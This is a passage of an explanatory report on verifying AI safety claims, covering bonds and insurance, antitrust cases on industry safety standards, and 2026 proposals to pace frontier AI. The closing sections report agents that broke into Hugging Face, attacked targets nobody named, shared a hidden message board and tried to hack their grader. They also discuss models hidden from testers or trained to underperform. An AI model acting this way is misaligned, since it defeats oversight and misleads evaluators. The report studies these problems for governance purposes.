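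A $200 million bond could also exclude small companies, which can't tie up that much money, though they may not need a bond that large. A startup that could earn only $1 million from a false claim, with a 20 percent chance of exposure, would need a bond of just over $4 million. But to set bonds this way, the scheme would have to estimate how much each company could gain from lying, and competitors should not see the sales forecasts that would show this.

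### Bounties, short sellers and replication bets

Bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting faults in software, are the best-established practice similar to staking. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues noted that bounty programs in computer security had paid out many millions of dollars. In July 2021, Twitter offered bounties to researchers who could find bias in its image-cropping algorithm, according to *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021).

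Bounties are easier to start than staking because a bounty hunter risks only time. But the company usually sets the reward and decides whether a report deserves it. Brundage and colleagues cautioned that there might be too few hunters to give much assurance, and that some faults would be hard to find even with a reward. An unclaimed bounty, like an unchallenged bond, therefore may not mean that the safety claim is true.

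Short sellers risk their own money. They borrow a company's shares, sell them and hope to buy them back at a lower price, so they can profit from exposing a fault without the company's consent. They can also profit from a false accusation if the share price falls before the company can refute it. In a staking scheme, B would earn nothing from a rumor, because money would change hands only after the arbiter's test.

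Bets on whether a published experiment will give the same result when repeated also depend on a later test. The odds show how likely the bettors think each result is. A bonded claim gives the public less information, because a lack of challengers could mean that potential challengers believe the claim, don't care about it or fear retaliation.

### Disasters that no test can rule out

Staking money on a claim requires a test that can settle the claim before the deadline. No test can show that a model will never help cause a pandemic, and if a pandemic later disproved that claim, the bond would be tiny compared with the damage. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

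Friedman's own proposal would give competitors a financial stake in preventing such disasters. If an AI company caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. Nuclear operators share the cost of accidents equally per reactor, but each AI company's share would depend on its risk, estimated from its computing power, model size and AI revenue. Because that formula mostly measures size, a large, careful developer could owe more than a small, reckless one.

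Sharing the cost might also tempt a company to take more risks. Friedman's main answer is to charge the other companies only after the responsible one has paid all it can. If its competitors still expected it to be reckless, they would have more reason to put pressure on it. Friedman acknowledges that none of this works if courts seldom hold AI developers liable.

The proposal assumes that developers take too little care partly because they could not pay for the worst outcomes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence of this problem, at least in its traditional form, among major AI developers. It gives more weight to competitive pressure to put short-term gains ahead of long-term safety. The two views are compatible if large developers can pay for most accidents but not for one that costs trillions. In that case, pooling liability would matter mainly for the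 worst accidents.

Cristian Trout (2024) would require developers to buy protection from the government against liability for uninsurable disasters. The price would depend on each developer's risk, estimated before any disaster revealed who was careless. The estimates would come from a survey of experts, including the developers themselves, so competitors would in effect be rating one another. The survey's scoring method is designed to reward honest answers, but honest answers can still be wrong, and the respondents could all overlook the same risk.

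### What insurers would cover in 2026

An insurer that covers an AI developer also has a financial stake in its safety. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* compares this to car insurance. Insurers pay for crashes, so they fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, and they want its ratings to be accurate. If AI developers had to carry liability insurance, their insurers would have a similar reason to check on them. Insurers also have no competing model to sell and little reason to fear retaliation.

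In 2026, however, many insurers were trying to avoid covering AI risks. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from business liability policies. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* (LaPorte, 2026) reports that state regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI from standard policies. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026), the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty".

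Specialist insurers offer separate AI policies with limits of $2 million to $50 million, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. One of them, Munich Re's aiSure, works rather like a staked claim. It pays out if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed threshold, as Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* explains.

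Frontier developers need far more coverage than this. Insurance Journal (2025) carried a report that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million in coverage, though one person familiar with the matter put the figure much lower. OpenAI had also discussed setting up a captive, its own insurance vehicle. That would set money aside for victims, but OpenAI would still be judging its own risks. In October 2026, Anthropic warned in its filing for a stock market listing that a catastrophic AI incident could cost more than insurers can cover. Sellers adds that Anthropic's insurance had not fully paid for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

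Investors could supply some of the missing money through catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes how these might work. Investors would deposit money in a separate legal entity and receive regular payments from the developer, but lose some or all of the deposit if a defined AI catastrophe occurred. This would give them a reason to study the developer's safety before buying. They would also need a precise definition of a catastrophe, which is as hard to write as a precise safety claim. An AI disaster might also hurt investors' other holdings, whereas a hurricane usually has little effect on financial markets.

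The insurance proposal closest to peer verification is a mutual insurer, like the one that covers American nuclear plants. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose that frontier developers fund one to enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research. They argue that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation. Members of a mutual would share the losses, so they would want to know what went wrong. Trout and Dattani have worked for the AI Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. But GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also lists a developers' mutual among the possible ways to cover catastrophic risks, along with catastrophe bonds and government support.

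### A shared bond fund and antitrust law

Developers might prefer to run a staking scheme together, with a common fund, standard claims and an arbiter they all pay. They would then have to agree on terms they could otherwise compete on. A company can try to win customers by offering a larger bond than its rivals, much as a carmaker can offer a longer warranty. If the members agreed on a maximum bond, they would end that competition, and a court might treat the agreement much like an agreement on prices.

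Other rules would also carry risks. High entry fees could keep newcomers from backing their claims. If members had to announce each claim well before launch, competitors would learn when a model was coming. If members also promised not to release a model until its claim had survived a challenge, the fund would restrict output, and any competitor could delay a launch by putting up a stake.

Like Felstead, Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements could survive the rule of reason, but suggests that Congress could remove the doubt by writing an antitrust exemption into a shared-liability law. Companies could also avoid much of the antitrust risk by keeping their money separate. Each would choose its own claims and bond, deposit the money with an independent escrow agent and accept challenges from anyone, all without consulting competitors.

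## Carmakers and a boiler standard: safety cooperation that broke competition law

A shared bond fund for AI safety claims could reduce competition among its members or keep newcomers out. Courts and enforcers have dealt with both problems in older industries. The Justice Department accused American carmakers of using joint research on smog to delay pollution controls, and the European Commission later fined German carmakers over a similar understanding. In the boiler trade, a manufacturer used a respected standards body to convince customers that a smaller competitor's product was unsafe.

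### The smog case

In January 1969, the Justice Department sued American Motors, Chrysler, Ford, General Motors and their trade association. According to The Pop History Dig, a history website, the department alleged that they had conspired since 1953 to delay pollution controls. The carmakers had agreed in 1953 to research car pollution together, and in 1955 they also agreed to license their patents on the controls to one another.

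Such agreements can spread a good invention quickly, but a carmaker that must share its invention gains no lead over its competitors, so it has less reason to pay for the research. *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1969), from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, summarizes the charges that the companies had conspired to eliminate competition in developing, making and installing the controls, and in buying patents from outsiders. Time's *Autos* reports the government's claim that they finally acted only because companies outside the industry had developed similar devices. Two of these, W. R. Grace and American Machine & Foundry, had offered exhaust controls, but the carmakers rejected them. The carmakers denied wrongdoing, and Chrysler said the charges would discourage joint work on pollution.

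No court decided who was right. A grand jury investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone, and the two sides then negotiated a settlement in which the carmakers admitted nothing. Many states and cities objected, because a judgment against the carmakers would have helped them win treble damages. The judge approved the settlement anyway in October 1969, but let the objectors request the grand jury's evidence. In *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, a later private case, the plaintiffs conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay. An appeals court dismissed suits by 22 states and others in 1976, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976).

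The settlement originally barred the carmakers from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from presenting a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) relaxed some of this for a last five years. Under the revised terms, the carmakers:

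- could do lawful joint research, but could not agree to delay installing a device or restrict one another's choice of date;
- could file joint statements with regulators, but could not agree to withhold individual ones;
- had to license the older shared patents to anyone who asked, without royalties;
- had to send the Justice Department a copy of certain agreements, such as any that limited publicity about their research.

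The ban on withholding individual statements protected regulators as well as customers. If four carmakers jointly tell a regulator that a device will not be ready for three years, the regulator has little evidence to challenge their estimate. But if one of them can say separately that it needs only a year, the others have to explain why they need longer.

### The German carmakers' AdBlue tanks

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million in July 2021. They and Daimler had spent five years coordinating how their diesel cars removed nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. The cars inject AdBlue, a urea solution, from a tank the driver has to refill. According to Portolano Cavallo's *For the first time the European Commission fines car manufacturers for collusion*, the system can cut nitrogen oxide emissions by 90 percent.

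According to the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), the companies coordinated tank sizes and the distance a car could travel between refills, and exchanged estimates of average AdBlue consumption. Average consumption equals tank size divided by that distance. For example, a hypothetical 10-liter tank that lasts 10,000 kilometers allows 1 liter per 1,000 kilometers. A carmaker that used 1.5 liters per 1,000 kilometers to get cleaner exhaust would need a 15-liter tank, or its customers would have to refill about every 6,700 kilometers. An understanding about both tank size and distance therefore tightly limits how much AdBlue a car can use.

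The law set a maximum for emissions, but a carmaker could still try to win customers by emitting less. In an explanation reprinted by EUbusiness, the Commission said the companies had removed the uncertainty about whether any of them would do so. Each could save on tank space without worrying that a competitor would advertise a cleaner car. Article 101 expressly mentions agreements that limit technical development, and the Commission classed this one as a restriction "by object", so it did not have to prove harmful effects. Ashurst, a law firm, notes that no earlier EU cartel decision had rested on limits to technical development alone, without price fixing, market sharing or limits on output. The Commission reduced the fines by 20 percent because the theory was new.

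Volkswagen paid €502 million and BMW €373 million, according to Autocar Professional's *EU fines BMW, VW for colluding with Daimler on emissions tech*. Daimler would have owed €727 million but escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* says that the company built its tanks well above the agreed sizes and that the Commission recognized this. BMW was still fined, so a company may be liable for discussing an unlawful limit even if it exceeds that limit in practice.

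On the day of the decision, the head of the Commission's competition department wrote to the carmakers about eight kinds of their cooperation that the department saw no reason to act against. The letter is the department's opinion and not a formal decision, but it is unusually practical.

| What the carmakers did together | Why the department did not object |
|---|---|
| Developed software for dosing AdBlue | Each company configured it for its own models |
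| Focused joint development on liquid systems | Each could still develop and sell other technology |
| Standardized the filler neck | Drivers could use any bottle or pump |
| Wrote quality requirements for parts | These were minimums that each company could exceed |
| Discussed quality standards for AdBlue | Suppliers could offer one product for all the cars |
| Discussed refill warnings | Customers did not appear to choose cars by their warnings |
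| Discussed a refill network | They needed one, and shared demand data only in anonymous, combined form |
| Prepared a common position on future emissions laws | They aimed only to influence legislation |

Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers for jeopardising* (2021) adds that the Commission found too little evidence against the companies' cooperation on particle filters for gasoline cars. The Commission had no indication that the companies had coordinated the use of illegal devices to cheat emissions tests.

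### When carmakers promise to do more

In July 2019, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to make cleaner cars than the federal government wanted to require. Their cars would average about 50 miles per gallon by 2026, compared with 40 under the Trump administration's plan, according to PYMNTS. The Justice Department opened an antitrust inquiry, which Fortune (2019) reported in September after Ford and Honda confirmed receiving letters.

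PYMNTS's *DOJ drops antitrust probe of auto makers in CA emissions deal* reports that the department wanted to know whether the four companies had settled the outlines of the deal among themselves. A carmaker that accepts a state's offer on its own has made no agreement with its competitors. But if the four had first agreed on how clean their cars would be, they would have stopped competing on emissions, even though the standard they chose was high. The department closed the inquiry in February 2020 without finding a violation.

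The inquiry may have had political origins. John W. Elias, a career Justice Department lawyer, told Congress that it began the day after President Trump criticized the arrangement on Twitter (*Testimony of John W. Elias*, 2020). By his account, the department also did not follow its usual procedures (Axios, *DOJ whistleblower to allege political interference in antitrust probes*, 2020). A spokeswoman strongly disagreed with his description of the antitrust division (Nixon Peabody, *Oversight of the DOJ*, 2020). Either way, a lawful safety agreement can still bring months of investigation if the government dislikes its purpose.

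Antitrust enforcers had more grounds to object to a later California agreement. In July 2023, four truck makers with about 99 percent of the American heavy-duty market signed a single document with the state's air regulator, promising to follow its emissions rules. The FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding The Clean Truck Partnership Investigation* (2025) describes the agreement as an output restriction because it capped sales of some trucks. The FTC worried that one truck maker might try to enforce the agreement against another. It objected even more to a clause that bound the companies whether or not the courts found that California had authority to impose the rules. If the state had no such authority, the document would have been only an agreement among competitors to sell less.

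The FTC closed the case in August 2025, after the truck makers promised in writing never to enforce the agreement against one another and to make their own sales decisions. It did not decide whether they had broken the law. In its statement, it also praised the administration's trucking policy at length, so a court might take a milder view. Still, AI developers that make safety promises to a state could avoid both problems fairly easily if each signed its own agreement, which only the state could enforce and which would lapse if the state lost its authority.

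### How a boiler code shut out Hydrolevel

Competitors can also use a safety standard to harm a rival. *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 1982, concerned a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. Without one, the boiler can overheat or explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for decades. Hydrolevel, a newcomer, sold a version with a time delay, and in early 1971 it won Brooklyn Union Gas as a customer from McDonnell & Miller.

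Forty-six states had adopted the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Volunteers, many of them from the industry, answer questions about what the code means. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was vice chairman of the subcommittee responsible for fuel cutoffs. Its chairman, T. R. Hardin, was an executive at an insurance company. The two met with others from McDonnell & Miller and decided to ask ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay satisfied the code. James and Hardin helped draft the letter so that the answer would be no, and another McDonnell & Miller executive sent it.

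ASME's staff followed their normal routine and passed the letter to the subcommittee's chairman, Hardin, who had helped to write it. He treated his reply as unofficial, which let him avoid showing it to the whole subcommittee. An ASME employee signed it without checking it and sent it out on the society's letterhead in April 1971. Hardin wrote that a cutoff must act immediately when the water reaches the lowest visible point on the gauge, and that with a delay nobody could be sure the water would stay above a dangerous level.

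The reasoning was wrong, because a manufacturer could mount a delayed cutoff higher. If the water falls by 1 centimeter a minute and the delay lasts two minutes, mounting the cutoff 2 centimeters higher is enough. But McDonnell & Miller had its salesmen tell customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the ASME code, and few customers were likely to check the argument.

Hydrolevel learned of the letter months later, from a former customer, and demanded a correction in March 1972. ASME referred the complaint to the same subcommittee, which James now chaired. In June, ASME wrote to Hydrolevel that the code did not prohibit time delays, but added a warning about them that James had suggested. Customers remained wary. After The Wall Street Journal described Hydrolevel's troubles in 1974, another ASME committee investigated. It failed to discover James's part in the original letter and commended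 him for being forthright. His role became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel then sued, but before the trial it had to sell all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and Hardin's employer for $75,000, while ASME went to trial and lost. The trial court awarded Hydrolevel more than $7 million, but an appeals court found the amount excessive and sent it back for recalculation. The Supreme Court upheld ASME's liability because Hardin had appeared to speak for ASME, and customers had believed the letter because of ASME's reputation. ASME argued that it should be liable only if it had approved of Hardin's conduct or if he had meant to benefit it. The majority replied that requiring approval would reward ASME for not finding out what its officials were doing, and that Hydrolevel had lost its customers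 no matter whom Hardin meant to help.

Justice Powell and two others dissented. They pointed out that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and feared it would stop answering them to protect itself. By then, however, ASME had begun publishing the questions and its answers, and had found and corrected a few technical errors as a result, according to a footnote in the Supreme Court's majority opinion.

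### Packing a vote on plastic pipe

Six years later, the justices considered a case involving a safety concern that was at least partly real. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. The code allowed builders to run wires through steel tubing, and in 1978 a manufacturer asked the association to allow plastic tubing too. Plastic was more flexible and cheaper to install, but there was scientific reason to worry that it would give off toxic fumes if a tall building caught fire.

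The association's rules allowed no single interest more than a third of the seats on an expert panel, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *Indian Head Inc v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation* (1987). The panel for electrical tubing at first rejected plastic, then approved it after further fact-finding and field demonstrations. The members who attended the annual meeting made the final decision, and no such limit applied there. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel tubing, and its allies recruited 230 people, including the wife of Allied's national sales director, to join the association and vote against plastic. Group leaders directed the recruits with walkie-talkies and hand signals, and plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted as instructed, the other members favored plastic by 390 to 164.

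The association's board rejected an appeal because the steel companies had circumvented its rules without violating them. But a jury found that Allied had restrained trade unreasonably, even though it genuinely believed, at least in part, that plastic was unsafe. The jury put the plastic manufacturer's lost profits at $3.8 million, or $11.4 million after trebling.

Allied argued that its conduct counted as lobbying because governments would adopt the code. Antitrust law allows competitors to lobby a government together, even if they hope to hurt a rival. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1988 that this protection did not cover companies that had a financial stake in a private association's decision and had themselves controlled it. Two dissenting justices thought the code was so likely to become law that Allied deserved the same protection as a lobbyist. The majority left Allied free to campaign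 publicly, lobby governments and present accurate evidence to a neutral standards body. The association had already approved plastic tubing for buildings under three stories in its 1984 code, and for all buildings in 1987.

### Questions for a shared AI standard

These cases suggest five questions for AI companies that want to set safety standards together. The questions are not an official legal test, and a company that answers them all well could still have to defend itself in court.

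- Is the standard a floor or a ceiling? A rule that developers make at least 1,000 attempts to jailbreak a model before release is a floor. An understanding that nobody will make more than 1,000, or advertise better protection, is a ceiling. Some rules are both. If every developer must test for at least 90 days, customers get more careful testing, but no developer can release a model sooner, and a court might see an output restriction.
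- May a member exceed it alone? Developers can research a safeguard together, but each should decide for itself when to install it and whether to go further. They should also avoid telling one another about those plans, because the German carmakers got into trouble partly by removing that uncertainty.
- Who judges? People with no product at stake should decide whether a model passes. A limit on industry votes is of little use if it applies to an expert panel but not to the final decision. If a review body borrows its staff from developers, it may also be liable when one of them misuses its name.
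- Is there an appeal? It should go to people who had no part in the verdict, and they should be able to examine the substance. Hydrolevel's complaint went back to James's subcommittee, and the fire association's board considered only whether anyone had broken its rules. An AI appeal would also have to be much faster, since a model may be out of date within months.
- Can outsiders take part? Smaller developers should have a say in the standard and be able to meet it at a reasonable cost. They need to know how the test works, though not the exact questions.

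### An imagined verdict on a smaller rival

Suppose two leading developers, A and B, write a test of whether models will help people make weapons. They test their own models and one from C, a smaller competitor, asking each model 2,000 questions drawn at random separately for that model. A model fails if it gives usable answers to more than 58 questions. A's model gives 52 usable answers, B's gives 56 and C's gives 60. A and B publish a joint report that calls C's model unsafe. Their sales staff show the report to a hospital chain, which cancels a contract with C.

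The pass mark is a minimum, and A and B remain free to make their own models safer, so the standard restricts them very little. Their treatment of C is much harder to defend. They wrote the questions, set the pass mark, judged the answers and benefited from the result, and C had no chance to reply. The pass mark also falls between B's score and C's, which suits them. If B's and C's models were equally safe, random draws of this size would still produce a gap of four or more answers about three-quarters of the time. C might also object that A and B tested its model without the filter that its customers use. If so, they made much the same mistake as Hardin, who judged the time delay without considering where the device was mounted.

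A and B could say that they honestly believed C's model was dangerous. That would help, because the Hydrolevel majority noted that its case did not involve a good-faith interpretation with reasonable safety grounds. But Allied Tube lost even though its belief was partly genuine. A and B also could not defend themselves by arguing that competition itself is unsafe, as the engineers tried to do in 1978. If the report cost C $20 million in profits and C won its case, A and B would owe three times that amount, or $60 million. They would take a greater risk if they also agreed to stop supplying C with computing power, because courts examine joint efforts to enforce a private standard more strictly than the standard itself.

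Now suppose an independent laboratory chooses the questions and fixes the pass mark before seeing any results. It tests all three models as customers use them, gives C a week to respond, and publishes every score with a margin of error. If C's model gave 400 usable answers in that test, customers would have good reason to avoid it, and C would have a weak antitrust case against A and B.

Even a week could be too long if someone were already using C's model to plan an attack. A could immediately warn C and the authorities on its own, without any agreement with B. A and B could also go to the government together, since the Allied Tube ruling still protects competitors who jointly ask public officials to act.

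## The 2026 call for a verified slowdown, and the lawsuit against it

In June 2026, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause its AI development if its leading competitors verifiably did the same. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a plan for slowing the whole industry, and leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly supported him. Within a week, four subscribers sued the companies, alleging an illegal agreement. A developer that will slow down only if its rivals do needs some way to check on them, but an arrangement for checking can also help a plaintiff prove that the companies agreed.

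### From the June essay to the September proposal

The Anthropic Institute, part of the company, made the June statement in an essay on recursive self-improvement, the stage at which an AI system could design and build its own successor without human help. The institute thought AI had not reached that stage but was speeding up AI research at an alarming rate. It saw little point in pausing alone, which "would change who the front-runner is" and might leave the least careful companies in the lead.

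The institute set demanding requirements for a meaningful pause, which Felstead recounts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). Several well-funded developers, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree in advance on what would start and end the pause and who would decide disputes. Felstead contrasts this with the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute asked every developer to stop training its most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed that letter, but no developer paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

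In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the frontier developers asked the US government, in *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, later put the number at about 1,337 and listed Google DeepMind, Meta, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence among their employers. The petition asked for the option of a slowdown, not an immediate one. But John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added a comment that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

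That summer, OpenAI's models also broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the break-in led to the discovery that models OpenAI was training had for months been able to use what amounted to a shared message board. He observed that people who had been debating the petition became much more alarmed as the details emerged.

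On September 1, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were already pausing some training and releases and giving some models to selected partners first, though neither was stopping entirely. OpenAI then delayed its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards, according to Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026). Days before Amodei's essay appeared, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives.

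### What Amodei proposed

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on September 12, gave two reasons for a change of mind. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. The incident hurt no one and did little economic damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of more capable agents might take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

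Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. By 2026, he thought, researchers could learn a great deal from existing models, and an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the danger. He used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make each model safe and having outsiders confirm that it was. Training and technical progress would continue.

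The plan had three steps, which companies and governments did not have to take strictly in order.

| Step | What it involves | Who committed to it on September 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each frontier developer gives an outside team lasting, employee-like access | Anthropic, whatever its rivals did; OpenAI promised the same later that day |
| Democratic coordination | Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress" | Nobody |
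| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek terms with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance | Nobody |

Only the first step bound Anthropic, and it did not require the company to slow down. Amodei called it the key to verifying any later commitment on pace. The second step posed most of the antitrust risk, and Amodei acknowledged that some forms of it were legally difficult and would need government support. The essay suggested that the government could mediate discussions between companies or issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

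Elon Musk, the head of SpaceXAI, replied that "Dario is right". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier and that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. In the same reply, quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Altman called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward and connected it to a standards body he had proposed two months earlier.

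Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. Limiting every company's pace would tend to preserve the leader's advantage, so Anthropic could gain from its own proposal even if Amodei was sincere.

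In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had taken first steps toward following a proposed law voluntarily. The law would rest on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Amodei also changed the second step from the September version, in which companies would coordinate with government support for the legally difficult parts, to one in which "democratic governments and industry" would govern the pace together. A company that slows down because a law requires it has made no agreement with its competitors, so the November version is legally much safer.

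The November essay is also hard to reconcile with the Anthropic Institute's essay from June. The Institute had wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause and expected Anthropic to join one under the right conditions. Amodei now called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he still wanted to slow it down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic says it needs to be near the front to raise the industry's standards, but pushes its rivals to move faster by staying there.

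### Four versions of a coordinated pause

The most developed plan for a joint pause is the one that Alaga and Schuett published in 2023. It starts from tests for dangerous capabilities, which makes it more specific than a general promise to slow down. Felstead summarizes it in five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and does not publish related research.
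3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models of their own.
4. Researchers analyze the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume work only once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

The third step does most to slow the race, because it removes the advantage a rival would otherwise gain from one company's bad result. It also requires the other developers to learn enough about the failed model to tell which of their own are similar. They would find out that a competitor had an unreleased model, roughly what it could do, and that its launch would be delayed.

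Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to put the scheme into practice, and Felstead assesses how antitrust law would treat each.

| Version | Why a developer pauses | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | It decides to, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | It signed a contract with the other developers | High; a court might find the contract per se illegal |
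| Mutual auditor | It signed a contract with an auditor that all the developers use | Lower than for a direct agreement, but still real |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation orders it to | None, if it is complying with the law |

The first version is the least risky but gives a developer no assurance about its rivals. OpenAI's charter shows how easily a company can move from this version toward the second. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting a careful competitor that comes close to building human-level AI first. Felstead regards stopping as OpenAI's own decision, but the competitor would presumably have to consent to the assistance, and the charter mentions working out the details "in case-by-case agreements".

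In the June Lawfare article, Felstead identified the central problem, which is that the features that make a pause effective (commitment, notice, verification and penalties for cheating) also establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A signed promise is evidence of what each company agreed to do. Notices of failed tests show that the companies communicated, and inspection records show that they carried out the agreement. If companies leave these features out to protect themselves, the result is something like the 2023 letter.

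Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward a pause that responds to test results and has outside monitoring, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not the companies' customers. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, treble damages and suits by state attorneys general. Felstead doubts they would recommend taking the risk, even if the company had a fair chance of winning.

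### What someone would have to verify

A pause and a slowdown require different evidence. To confirm a pause, an inspector must establish that the company is not training a new frontier model. The company would still be running thousands of chips to serve its customers, so someone looking at a data center from outside could not easily tell whether it was also training a model. The inspector would need records of what the chips were doing and some assurance that the company had no others.

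A slowdown also needs a measure of speed. Felstead cites a finding by METR, the nonprofit evaluator, that the length of the software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles about every four months. Suppose developers promised to go no faster than that, and one of them secretly doubled the length every two months. After four months, its best model would handle tasks four times as long as at the start, though the limit allowed only twice as long. But if measurements of growth could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, an honest company might appear to have achieved threefold growth and the cheater only 2.7-fold. Test scores could not reliably separate the two for nearly five months, and by then the cheater's model could handle tasks more than twice as long as the rule allowed.

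The company could also keep its best model away from the testers, or train it to do badly on the test. An inspector who could read the training records and talk to staff would be more likely to notice either trick, and could notice it sooner. Other useful evidence would include how much of a company's research is done by AI, how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, and whether its staff already use a model that outsiders have not seen.

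Most of these facts are competitively sensitive, so rivals should not learn them. In June, the Anthropic Institute wanted each developer to verify that the others had stopped. In September, Amodei gave the verification to outsiders. A rival would then need to learn only the result, for example that a company had stayed within its limit last quarter.

Verification between countries is even harder, because an American nonprofit is unlikely to get employee-like access to a Chinese developer. Amodei's third step leaves that problem to governments.

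### Embedded evaluators in place of rivals

Amodei wants embedded evaluators to check whether a company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, to report incidents, and to help assess training methods as well as finished models. OpenAI and Anthropic could do none of this in their 2025 tests, which covered only models already on sale. An embedded evaluator has no competing model to promote and can stay long enough to see how the company normally behaves.

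The arrangement is also easier to defend under antitrust law. Each company can invite an evaluator without consulting its competitors, and the evaluator can report to the public instead of to a rival. If several companies chose the same evaluator, they would have something like Alaga and Schuett's mutual auditor, but without the promise to pause when another client fails an evaluation. The antitrust risk would return if the evaluator shared one client's plans with another, or if the companies agreed to adjust their pace based on its reports.

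Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the bank supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison is only partly apt, because bank supervisors have legal powers, whereas METR, a nonprofit he gives as an example of a suitable evaluator, can work inside a company only if the company agrees.

That dependence is one reason to question METR's independence. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its assessments. But AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them, which it needs for its evaluations and other research. A company might be less willing to invite back an evaluator that embarrassed it. The audit firms that hired a more lenient reviewer after a bad review had similar leverage over their reviewers.

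METR also has limited capacity. One of its two reports on Anthropic drew on interviews with employees and about 11 weeks of internal data. Working at that depth continuously at every frontier developer would take many more people with rare skills, and the developers want to hire those people too. METR also has no authority to demand a document, stop a training run or delay a release.

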